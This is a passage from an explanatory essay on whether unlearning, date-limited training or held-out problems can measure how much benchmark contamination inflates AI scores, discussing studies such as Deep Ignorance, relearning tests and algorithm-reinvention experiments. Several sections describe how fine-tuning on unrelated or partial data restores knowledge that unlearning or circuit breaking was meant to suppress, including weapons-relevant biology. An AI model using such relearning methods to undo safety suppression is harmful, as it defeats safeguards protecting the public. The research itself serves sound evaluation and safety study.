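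In the earlier example where the birdsong medal depends on a single token, retraining without the notebook cuts the probability of that token from 60% to 20% and raises its loss from 0.51 to 1.61. Gradient ascent keeps raising the loss past 1.61. At a probability of 1% the loss is 4.61, which is an even better score under the formula. The retention term may slow this down, but nothing in the objective stops training at 20%.

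Other methods have different targets. One trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the forget set. Another, called RMU, pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction when it reads text from the forget set. A model that never read the notebook would not match either target.

### Unlearned models next to retrained ones

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained the kind of model that unlearning tries to imitate. They wanted language models without biology knowledge relevant to weapons, so they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on the subject. Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a more careful version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents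 from the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tests. On questions about the missing subject, they scored at about chance when they rated each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps.

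For comparison, the team took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activations on unwanted text. At first, this suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid the circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores on the missing subject didn't change.

Earlier studies had found the same weakness. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, almost completely restored the performance of two unlearned models by training them on unrelated data. Rewording a question or putting five worked examples before it could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, fine-tuned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have lost, then tested them on others that could not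 be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the facts in the test must still have been in the parameters.

An unlearned model may fail to relearn the forgotten material because the model is broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two versions whose general behaviour had changed little regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy on the forgotten material. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, which could easily be mistaken for successful removal.

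*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the quick recoveries to existing methods mostly changing a model's internal representations along a few dominant directions, which fine-tuning easily reverses. Newer methods come closer to matching retraining. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slows relearning but still falls short of retraining. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the best version stayed close to the retrained model even after fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten examples.

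Models aren't fine-tuned during a benchmark, so if an edited model gave the same answers as the oracle throughout the test, its score would be right whatever its parameters still contained. But a model can match the oracle's outputs and still retain what it was meant to unlearn. Lee and colleagues trained small models on English and Korean text, trained an oracle on the English alone, and then adjusted the bilingual model until its outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly on both languages. The adjusted model still relearned Korean much faster than the oracle did.

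But matching the oracle's outputs requires training the oracle first, which is the expense that unlearning is supposed to avoid. Developers without an oracle have to hope that good behaviour on the forget set carries over to the test. That is doubtful when the forget set is a list of short questions and the test is a Kaggle competition in which an agent can work for 24 hours, try many approaches and remind itself of things.

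Lee and colleagues also found a way to make unlearning last. They unlearned the capability, damaged the model by mixing random noise into all its parameters, and then trained the damaged copy to imitate the undamaged unlearned model. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained on filtered data, but the method still used 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining.

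The easiest alternative to retraining is to tell a model to pretend it has never heard of something. D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The Value of Not Knowing*, which studied whether ignorance of a field makes models more inventive. When asked for new ways to clean teeth, the model told to pretend often described a toothbrush and sometimes ignored the instruction. A model of about a billion parameters, trained from scratch on text with dental hygiene filtered out, suggested a "tongue stone" that the user moves around with the tongue. The second model's answer shows how a model behaves when it lacks the knowledge and has not been trained to avoid the subject.

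Retraining models with 7 billion parameters was too expensive for the creativity study. Standard unlearning methods tended to produce incoherent text or refusals in early trials, so the researchers instead kept fine-tuning on data without the topic until the model did badly on a test of it. The models stayed coherent but still mentioned common items from the field. This partial forgetting was enough for studying creativity, but it would not be enough to measure how many medals a model won because it had trained on a notebook.

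### Forgetting everything that leads to a result

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes using unlearning to test whether language models can make discoveries. In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system to see what depends on it. Here, they would make a model forget a known scientific result, T, then ask it to derive T again using only permitted axioms and tools.

Forgetting the statement of T isn't enough, because the model could reassemble it from what is left. Yang therefore defines a forget-closure, written F(T), which contains:

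- direct statements of T, including its proofs and code
- paraphrases
- intermediate lemmas and building blocks that entail T
- longer chains of reasoning that lead to T
- other formulations that give the same answer

After unlearning all of this, and before running the test, researchers would check whether the model still knows T. They would ask about T in different words, look for traces of it in the model's internal activations, and see whether light fine-tuning brings it back. Yang suggests starting with a result that a machine can check, either a mid-level theorem that a proof assistant can verify or the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm (KMP), a fast way to find a word in a text.

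Yang's position paper includes no experiments. Its most useful idea is the closure, which deals with the problem that removing one copy of a result makes no difference when many others exist. The closure is also the least definite part of the proposal. The axioms of arithmetic entail every theorem provable from them, so a rule that removes whatever entails T has to stop somewhere, and the result of the test depends on where it stops.

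Using the closure also measures something somewhat different from a removal effect. For the birdsong competition, F(T) would include pseudo-labelling, which the human entrants were free to use. A model that fails after forgetting it has therefore failed a harder test than the entrants faced.

Finding the right text to unlearn is hard even when the target is clear. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tried to make models stop reproducing particular songs and books. They found exact overlaps with the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents in one training collection. Across the web, the lyrics also appear in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a sandwich review.

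Unlearning with forget sets built by a standard keyword search of a pretraining collection reduced the passages that six models could reproduce from the chosen works by 21% on average, but it also reduced passages from works meant to be kept by 23%. Another trial used the exact passages from the evaluation as the forget sets. This suppressed the chosen works almost completely but again damaged other works, and some models also lost general ability. The forget-closure of a method like pseudo-labelling would be harder to assemble than that of a song, because a method has no fixed words to search for.

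### Twenty algorithms

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, turned Yang's idea into an experiment. They chose 20 classic algorithms, such as Dijkstra's (which finds the shortest route through a network), Strassen's (which multiplies matrices with fewer multiplications) and KMP. The three open models they used were Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion parameters each, and Gemma-4-12B, with 12 billion. They unlearned each algorithm from a separate copy of each model, which made 60 copies in all.

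They used reinforcement learning for the forgetting. The model answered 40 to 60 questions about the concept, such as "How to solve the shortest path problem?", sixteen times each. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged every answer, and an answer earned a reward of 1 only if it revealed nothing about the algorithm and was still readable. All other answers earned 0. Training then used each answer's advantage:

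advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward, those four have an advantage of about 1.7 and the other twelve about −0.6, so training makes answers like the four more likely. If none earns a reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. This happened at the start, because the models explained Dijkstra's algorithm every time. Zhao and colleagues solved this by first fine-tuning each model on about 3,000 examples of not recognising the name. They made these examples by replacing the algorithm's name with a random string, collecting answers in which the original model said it didn't know the algorithm, and then putting the real name back.

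They also began each answer in the forgetting phase with words like "Okay, I remember it:", so that the model couldn't meet the forgetting objective just by opening with a refusal. The retention term used about 20,000 mathematics and coding examples with the original model's answers.

After unlearning, between 90% and 96% of answers to test questions about the algorithms revealed nothing about them, depending on the model. Each unlearned model then got a programming task that required the algorithm or something equally fast. It could run code, and after a failed submission a second copy of the model gave it feedback on the error, for up to 20 rounds. The three hint levels, with 128 attempts at each, were no hint, a general idea, and step-by-step instructions in plain language. A program had to pass the tests within a time limit, and Zhao and colleagues read every accepted program to exclude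 false successes. For example, one Gemma program passed by sampling 64 positions in a list, although the task was to find the majority item with certainty.

Without hints, the models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms at least once and never recovered the other 9. Averaged over all 20, Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 30.1% of attempts (down from 80.7% before unlearning), Gemma in 35.2% (down from 80.3%) and Qwen3-4B-Instruct in 6.6% (down from 38.0%). The results followed difficulty closely. The models together recovered 11 of the 12 algorithms rated 2 or 3 on an eight-level scale from a Chinese programming site, but none of the six rated 4 to 7. They also never recovered Strassen's algorithm or the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform, which had no rating.

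The table gives Gemma's success rates, in percent, for some of the algorithms.

| Algorithm (difficulty) | Original, no hint | Unlearned, no hint | Original, step-by-step | Unlearned, step-by-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane (2) | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Dijkstra (3) | 52.3 | 88.3 | 84.4 | 100.0 |
| Prim (3) | 85.9 | 3.1 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| KMP (4) | 89.1 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 85.9 |
| Manacher (5) | 94.5 | 0.0 | 93.8 | 15.6 |
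| Stoer–Wagner (6) | 93.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 6.2 |
| Hungarian (7) | 82.0 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 17.2 |
| Strassen (unrated) | 60.9 | 0.0 | 62.5 | 88.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 80.3 | 35.2 | 84.3 | 73.2 |

The general hint raised Gemma's average only to 40.5%. With step-by-step instructions, both Gemma and Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a working program at least once for each of the 20 algorithms.

Feedback helped the models persist but didn't help them find new ideas. Without feedback, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave up early and succeeded in 20.5% of attempts. With feedback from the stronger DeepSeek model, it succeeded in 36.6%, but it recovered ten algorithms in both cases.

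### Blocking only the name

In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues left the models' parameters unchanged but stopped the models from writing the algorithm's name. They gave zero probability to the tokens that begin the name, its common misspellings and the names of related algorithms. For Dijkstra's algorithm on the smaller Qwen model, they blocked 42 tokens. They ran this test on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Gemma-4-12B and two larger models.

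| Model | Normal | Name blocked | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 80.7% | 57.9% | 28% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 80.3% | 48.9% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 93.8% | 75.9% | 19% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.6% | 77.8% | 21% |

The models still had all their knowledge of the algorithms, so the fall suggests that they often rely on an algorithm's name to find the solution. Some of the fall comes from general damage, because the blocked tokens include ordinary ones, such as a capital D. Average scores on unrelated tests also fell, by 6.0 points in mathematics and 3.7 in coding. But general damage can't explain why the two smaller models dropped to zero on Stoer–Wagner and hardly changed on Euclid's algorithm.

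This is useful for studying contamination because it takes little compute and shows how a model reaches an answer. But it doesn't estimate a removal effect, because an agent that can't write "pseudo-labelling" may still remember the winner's trick and write the code for it.

### Whether the failures show a lack of invention

Zhao and colleagues treat the unlearned models' recovery rates as an approximate upper bound on what the models could invent. They reason that unlearning leaves some knowledge behind, which can only help. Between 18% and 28% of answers to the test questions on Dijkstra's algorithm still revealed some knowledge of it. The tasks also state how fast the program has to be, so the model knows that a solution that fast exists, which Strassen did not know when he started.

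The bound fails if unlearning also damaged the model's other abilities, and there are signs that it did. After unlearning, Gemma's average score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 82.2% to 68.0%. The copy that had unlearned the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform scored 45.6%, so it may have failed to recover the transform mainly because of this damage rather than an inability to invent it.

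A more specific problem is that training punished the models for working the algorithm out, which the test then asked them to do. The judge was instructed to withhold the reward whenever an answer correctly described the algorithm's core mechanism, even if the model presented it as a fresh derivation. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the judge also had to treat any suggestion of using a priority queue to find shortest paths as disclosure. In one failed attempt that Zhao and colleagues print, the unlearned model brings up a priority queue, rejects it as belonging to Prim's algorithm, and keeps submitting a slower method until round 20. A model never trained on Dijkstra's algorithm would have no particular reason to reject the idea.

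Zhao and colleagues anticipate this kind of objection. They kept the programming tasks out of the forgetting phase and argue that, since hints restore most of the models' performance, the models must still be able to write such programs. *Deep Ignorance* supports this reasoning. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage with the answer in the prompt, their filtered models used it well, as we would expect from a model that merely lacks a fact. Models with circuit breaking did badly even with the passage.

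The results on that test are mixed. With step-by-step instructions, at least one of the two reasoning models (Gemma and Qwen3-4B-Thinking) did about as well as its original version on five of the nine unrecovered algorithms, including KMP and Strassen's. Both stayed far below their originals on Manacher's, Hierholzer's and the Stoer–Wagner algorithms, and Gemma also did on the Hungarian algorithm. If a model can't write a program from detailed instructions but its original can, it has lost more than its memory of the algorithm, so its score of zero without hints is weak evidence about whether it could have invented the algorithm.

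Even for the other five, the hints show only that the models can carry out an idea they are given. They don't show that the models were free to propose it, because the step-by-step instructions supply the mechanism that training had punished the models for stating.

In the table's Dijkstra row, Gemma wrote a correct program in 88.3% of attempts after unlearning, up from 52.3% before. Unlearning probably changed how the model approaches the task in some unrelated way. Otherwise, the increase would mean that reading about Dijkstra's algorithm had made the model much worse at it. Zhao and colleagues ran the unlearning once for each model and algorithm, so nobody knows how much these rates vary from run to run.

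They suggest retraining without the target knowledge as future work. *Deep Ignorance* shows that a research team can do this with models roughly the size of theirs, although O'Brien and colleagues didn't train their models to compete with the best of that size. A model retrained without the Stoer–Wagner algorithm would show whether the zeros come from missing knowledge or from the unlearning itself.

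These results reveal little about the strongest systems of late 2026. Zhao and colleagues conclude that current language models have limited ability to invent foundational algorithms, but they applied unlearning only to models of up to 12 billion parameters. In the name-blocking test, their two larger models lost less and still solved every task at least some of the time. D'Ambrosio and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model that had partly forgotten backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in neural networks. It had no better ideas about backpropagation than the ordinary model, though they suspect that a larger one might. More direct evidence about frontier systems comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system built on language models. As Zhao and colleagues note, it has found algorithms that beat the best human-designed ones on selected tasks, so no training document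 could have contained those algorithms.

### Unlearning to correct a benchmark score

Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026), in *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, used unlearning to estimate a clean score and trained clean models to check the result. They randomly split each of two multiple-choice benchmarks in half, fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on one half to contaminate them, and fine-tuned comparison models on the other half. Each half therefore has a score from models that were not trained on it.

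Their method doesn't require knowing which questions leaked. It uses five contaminated models that trained on the same data in different orders. All five tend to be sure of the answer to an easy question. On a hard question that they have memorized, their confidence varies more, because memorization depends on when in training each model met the question. If σ is the standard deviation of the five probabilities for the right answer, the correction is

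corrected probability = (1 − 2σ) × original probability

Suppose the five models assign the right answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20. Then σ is about 0.30, and the correction cuts a probability of 0.95 to about 0.38. The other options share the remaining probability. Sun and colleagues either apply the correction directly to a model's answers or, in the unlearning version, fine-tune the model to produce the corrected probabilities.

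These are the percentages of questions that Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The last column is the average of the two equal halves.

| Llama-3.2-3B | Leaked half | Unleaked half | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the leak | 43.4 | 42.2 | 42.8 |
| Contaminated | 60.6 | 42.2 | 51.4 |
| Direct correction | 43.7 | 30.0 | 36.9 |
| Unlearning | 52.1 | 33.3 | 42.7 |

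Unlearning gave a score of 42.7% on the whole test, close to the true clean score of 42.8%, because exactly half of the test had leaked and two errors cancelled. The score was about 9 points too high on the leaked half and about 9 points too low on the unleaked half. If a tenth of the test had leaked, the estimate would have been about 7 points too low. The formula can only lower the probability of a right answer, so ordinary disagreement between the models also lowers the score on clean questions.

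For this reason, Sun and colleagues argue that researchers should check corrections question by question. In the contaminated Llama model, the probability of the right answer on the leaked half differed from the clean models' by 0.23 on average. Unlearning reduced this difference to 0.17, and the direct correction reduced it to 0.15. Rewording the questions and shuffling the options lowered accuracy on the leaked half to 51.8%, closer to the clean models' score, but left the average difference at 0.23. The method from *When Benchmarks Leak*, which steers a model's answers towards those of a reference model during the test, brought accuracy on the leaked half close to the clean models', at 42.7%, but also lowered accuracy on the unleaked half to 32.0%.

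The contamination in this experiment came from a short round of fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger found that tests on knowledge added this way can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. The method also needs several copies of the model trained in different orders, which developers of large models rarely have. Its formula adjusts the probabilities of a few listed answers, so it would have to change for an agent that writes a whole program.

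## Models trained only on text from before a date

A developer could remove every copy of the birdsong winner's solution from the training data, without searching for copies, by leaving out everything written after the competition's deadline. This excludes the notebook, its forks, the blog posts and the forum thread that reveals the solution comment by comment. A model trained only on text from before a chosen date is a date-limited model. Its training data contains roughly the information the human entrants could have had, so comparing its medal rate with theirs is fair.

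A date cut also removes everything else people wrote after the deadline, including textbooks, software manuals and unrelated papers. It also requires training from scratch, which unlearning avoids. Suppose again that an agent wins a medal in 90% of its attempts, but would win in 30% if no document in its training data described the winning solution. A model trained only on text from before the deadline might win in 10%. The date cut then gives a removal effect of 0.80, of which 0.60 comes from losing the solution and 0.20 from losing general knowledge.

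### talkie

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, drawn from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a second model, with the same architecture and amount of computation, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web text.

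Talkie did about as well as its twin on tests of basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Some of the knowledge questions made no sense from the standpoint of 1930, and dropping them roughly halved the gap.

The rest of the gap must have other causes. Levine and colleagues suspect that these are the mix of subjects and the quality of the text, since software had to transcribe all of it from paper. In controlled experiments, models trained on conventional machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. In the code's notes, the talkie-lm team warns that the twins' training texts differ in subject matter as well as date, so researchers should be careful when drawing conclusions from comparisons between the two.

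Levine and colleagues also tested whether models that had never read about computers could learn to program. They gave HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, to pairs of models of increasing size. In each pair, one model was trained on old text and the other on text from the web. The prompt included a few Python functions as examples. Each model had 100 tries at each problem and solved it if at least one program was correct.

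The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than their twins, though the old-text models improved slowly with scale. All their correct programs were either simple one-liners or small changes to an example in the prompt. One prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

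Talkie can't have recalled that answer from a Python tutorial, so this is good evidence that it generalized, though only a little. The gap between Talkie and its modern twin doesn't measure how much the twin gained from reading HumanEval's published solutions, because it also includes the effect of reading a great deal of other code.

The team planned to release a larger model, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in summer 2026, but it does not seem to have appeared. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using such models to study human thinking, still listed the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest of its kind. Even the planned model would be far weaker than the agents that developers now test on MLE-bench.

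### How later text gets in

Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus for anachronisms, but some later text got through. When they asked an earlier 7-billion-parameter talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, its answer was Franklin D. Roosevelt, with a list of New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can also produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such leaks can come from misdated documents or from old books with modern introductions and footnotes. Newer transcription software makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserts modern facts that aren't in the original text.

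*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures how common leaks are. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a 1913 cut-off, and asked it and several similar models about 1,744 historical events. The conversational version of talkie showed real knowledge of 53.3% of the events from before its cut-off and 0.9% of the later ones, or about nine events. When answers also had to give the right year, the figures fell to 34.5% and zero.

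Two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, were traced to the way libraries date periodicals. The catalogue may give the year a series began, so later volumes of an old journal passed the date filter. Similarly, if a Kaggle user edits an old forum post to add the winning solution, the post may keep its original date.

A leak rate below 1% is low enough for many historical questions, but it is less reassuring in a dispute over one notebook, where a single leaked copy might be enough to teach the model the solution. The test could also miss leaks, because talkie failed to describe nearly half of the events from before its cut-off, even though its training data presumably covered many of them.

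Modern influence also enters after pretraining. Levine and colleagues first taught talkie to answer requests with examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to write answers more like the ones Sonnet preferred. Over this phase, the judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. A final round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. After this kind of training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in lists, like a modern web article.

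For a chat model, a modern judge mostly affects style. It would be a bigger problem if researchers trained a date-limited model to do research, because the judge might know which method later worked and prefer answers closer to it. Luo and colleagues were stricter, accepting a training answer only if all its words came from a passage written before 1913 or from a short list of words like "the" and "this". They still used a modern model to write some of the questions.

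Even the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, can carry information from after the cut-off. *SciTBERT* (2026), which presents date-limited models for scientific and technical text, points out that a tokenizer built from later text may give compact tokens to terms that were still rare at the cut-off.

### A checkpoint for every year

A 1930 cut-off is too early to be useful for a Kaggle competition from 2018. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) used more recent text, so that they could test financial forecasts with models whose training text didn't reveal what happened to share prices. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens of web text in date order, and saved a checkpoint after each year's text from 2013 to 2024.

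If a notebook appeared in March 2019, the checkpoint from December 2018 has not trained on it, but the one from December 2019 may have. Comparing their scores narrows the difference in training data to a single year of text. The later checkpoint has still trained on very roughly 80 billion more tokens, which could raise its score even without the notebook. Researchers could allow for this by checking how much the score rises in other years. A rise of six points in 2019 would look suspicious if the usual rise were one point.

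On seven standard tests of common sense and elementary science, the 2024 checkpoint of the larger model averaged 58.1%. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of about the same size with no date limit, averaged 69.2%. Kelly and colleagues say that models lose "very little" performance by avoiding later text, and they attribute the remaining gap mostly to scale. That is fair for some tests, such as one on everyday physical tasks, where the models scored 78.9% and 80.0%. But on the harder of two school science tests they scored 35.1% and 54.9%, and science is closer to what a research benchmark measures.

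These models can't work as research agents either. They can read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and many Kaggle notebooks are longer than that. Kelly and colleagues also fine-tuned them on modern instructions, after filtering out examples that mentioned real-world events from after the cut-off. The filter kept 100,114 of the 106,790 examples in one set of coding exercises. Coding exercises seldom mention dated events, so the filter could let through programming techniques invented after 2013.

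### Rediscovering physics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends such tests, giving a model only the observations and consistency requirements that physicists had before relativity. The paper argues that if AI systems could rediscover old theories but failed to find new ones, the obstacle might lie in physics and not only in AI.

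The paper mentions one recent attempt, the Machina Mirabilis project. Its model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on text from 1900 or earlier. When Luo and colleagues gave GPT-1900 the harder school science test, it got 23.9% right, about the same as guessing among four options. If a model this weak doesn't find relativity, we learn little about what a stronger date-limited model could do.

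A success would also need careful checking. GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern language models had written freely, so it could have picked up some later physics from them. Researchers who choose which observations to put in the prompt also already know which ones matter, whereas Einstein had to work that out himself.

### The same model on older and newer papers

Testing an existing model on papers from before and after its training cut-off takes far less computation. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) does this with 30 neuroscience papers, each turned into a branching set of questions, studies and results. An agent chooses a question, proposes a study, reads the relevant result from the paper, and eventually draws conclusions. Another language model compares these with the paper's conclusions.

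OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet did worse on papers published after their cut-offs, but DeepSeek-R1 did not. Cui takes the drop as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on familiar knowledge, but also says the finding needs stricter controls.

Thirty papers is a small sample for comparing scores before and after a training cut-off. The models' average scores for conclusions ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. If 15 papers fell on each side of a cut-off and scores varied between papers with a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.07, so even a drop of 0.14 could be due to chance. The cut-offs are also uncertain. Cui lists September 2025 as the cut-off for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but the model was released that month, which leaves no time to finish training and testing it.

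The main problem is that newer papers differ from older ones in other ways, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. They may address harder questions, because researchers have already answered the easy ones, or cover topics that have only recently become popular. They also build on other recent papers. A model that lacks this background will do worse on a new paper even if reading that particular paper would not have helped.

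Unfamiliar wording can lower scores too. Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions about everyday activities in 1800s prose, keeping the difficulty about the same. The score of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0%, while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, although nothing had been removed from either model's training data.

Comparing two models with different cut-offs helps separate these effects. In this invented example, both models could have trained on the older papers, but only the one with the later cut-off could have trained on the newer ones.

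| | Older papers | Newer papers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the earlier cut-off | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model with the later cut-off | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

Both groups of papers are older than the second model's cut-off, so the cut-off can't explain its drop of 0.05. The newer papers are probably harder. If they are harder by the same amount for the first model, only the remaining 0.05 of that model's drop comes from missing the text written between the two cut-offs. That 0.05 still measures the effect of all that text, not the effect of one paper.

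### Problems that nobody had solved

If a model solves an open problem, no training document contained the answer. The set of target documents is empty, so the removal effect is zero and no retraining is needed to measure it.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refutes two well-known hypotheses in computer science. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

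The first hypothesis concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A known method takes about n² steps, and the hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2. The second concerns all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The standard method takes about n³ steps, and researchers believed the exponent could not go below 3. The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves only about 1% of the steps, even if each step takes no longer than before. But researchers had based many other results in the field on the assumption that no such improvement was possible.

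The model's training data probably contained many statements that the hypotheses were true. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two computer scientists, includes a draft from about two years earlier that calls both hypotheses widely believed. The draft's only evidence was that many people had looked for faster methods and failed, which its author said was not mathematical evidence.

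The ideas used in the proof had already been published. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe the new algorithm as a modification of Coppersmith's matrix multiplication method, which uses an identity found by Schönhage. Earlier papers had shown that a faster algorithm of this kind would also speed up 3SUM and shortest paths. Vassilevska Williams had suggested the same approach to her students, one of whom recorded unsuccessful attempts in private notes. She later gave those notes and two published papers to released Claude models, which reached the refutation in two prompts.

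The result shows that the model did not recall the answer, but it may still have depended on particular documents. It might well have failed if the developer had left Coppersmith's paper and everything derived from it out of the training data. Nobody would call that dependence contamination, because human researchers had the same papers.

Solved open problems show that some models can produce new research results, but not how often a model would win old Kaggle competitions without having seen the winning notebooks. A model that can prove a new theorem could still copy a published solution to another problem. A single solved problem also doesn't give a success rate. To measure one, evaluators would need to choose a list of open problems in advance and count the failures too.

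### Using a date cut to judge one notebook

A date-limited model's successes are more informative than its failures. If a model trained only on text from before the birdsong deadline won medals as often as the ordinary model, the winner's notebook could hardly explain the ordinary model's score, provided that nothing had leaked. If the date-limited model won far fewer, the cause could be the missing notebook, the missing years of other text or poorer training data. The measured effect is an upper limit on the notebook's contribution as long as the other later text helps or makes no difference. In the example at the start of this section, that limit is 0.80 and the true effect of all the documents describing the solution is 0.60.

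Moving the cutoff closer to the notebook's date reduces this limitation but does not remove it. After a Kaggle competition ends, the winner and the runners-up may post their solutions within days of each other, in which case no cutoff date separates the winner's notebook from the rest. For papers, the relevant date is when the result first became public, which may have been in a preprint or a talk months before the conference.

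A date-limited model would be more useful as the starting point for an injection experiment. Researchers could take two copies of a checkpoint whose training text ends just before the deadline, train both further, and include the winner's notebook in the new training data of only one. Barring leaks, the checkpoint's own training data would contain no copy of the notebook, so the researchers wouldn't have to find and delete the forks and blog posts first. The result would also exclude the effect of other text written since the deadline. Nobody has yet trained a date-limited model that is good enough at programming to win a medal, with or without the notebook.

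## Learning a method from a paper versus recalling its answer

The central objection to defining contamination by removal is that it doesn't distinguish recalling an answer from learning how to work one out. A model's score could drop in either case when its developer leaves out a document. For example, a researcher who learned a technique from the only paper that describes it couldn't have got her results without that paper, but nobody would say she had recalled them.

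The 2026 records for elliptic curves show how much learning a method from a paper can differ from recalling its answer. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Mathematicians look for its rational points, which are solutions where x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. They can calculate all of these points from a few starting points, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent starting points needed. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and nobody knows whether there is an upper limit.

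In 2006 the Harvard mathematician Noam Elkies found an elliptic curve with a rank of at least 28, up from the previous record of 24. As Quanta Magazine (2024) explains, Elkies took a K3 surface, a kind of surface that can be sliced into infinitely many elliptic curves, and found the new curve among the slices. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) reports that Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun used the same surface to reach rank 29 in 2024. Its slices generally have 17 independent points, and their search found 12 more on the record curve.

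In August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the engineer Ava Howell posted elliptic curves with ranks of at least 30 and 31. They used an internal version of the language model Claude and a relatively simple prompt, according to Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. Other searchers have since reached rank 32. But all the new curves came from the technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (November 2026). Epoch AI, which set the rank-30 curve as a challenge for AI systems in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, had hoped that a solution would come from "a useful new idea".

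As with the 3SUM result, Claude can't have recalled an answer that nobody had found. But if Anthropic had left Elkies's work and everything based on it out of the training data, Claude would probably have failed, so those documents probably have a large removal effect. The University of Sydney team that found one of the three known rank-32 curves also used Elkies's technique, and would probably have failed without it too. If every dependence on a document counted as contamination, we would have to discount all of these records.

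We can avoid this by counting a document as a target only if it contains the answer. The new curves then have no target documents. This rule doesn't help with the birdsong competition, because the winner's notebook contains both the method and the answer, and a developer can't leave out one without the other.

### Comparing the target with sibling tasks

The main repair is to test the same models on more tasks. A sibling task needs the same method as the target task but has a different answer. For the birdsong competition, a sibling might be a contest to identify frogs from a few labelled recordings and many unlabelled ones. The winner's notebook doesn't contain the answer to the frog contest, so it should help there only by teaching pseudo-labelling. Researchers can therefore subtract one removal effect from the other:

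answer-specific effect = removal effect on the target − average removal effect on the siblings

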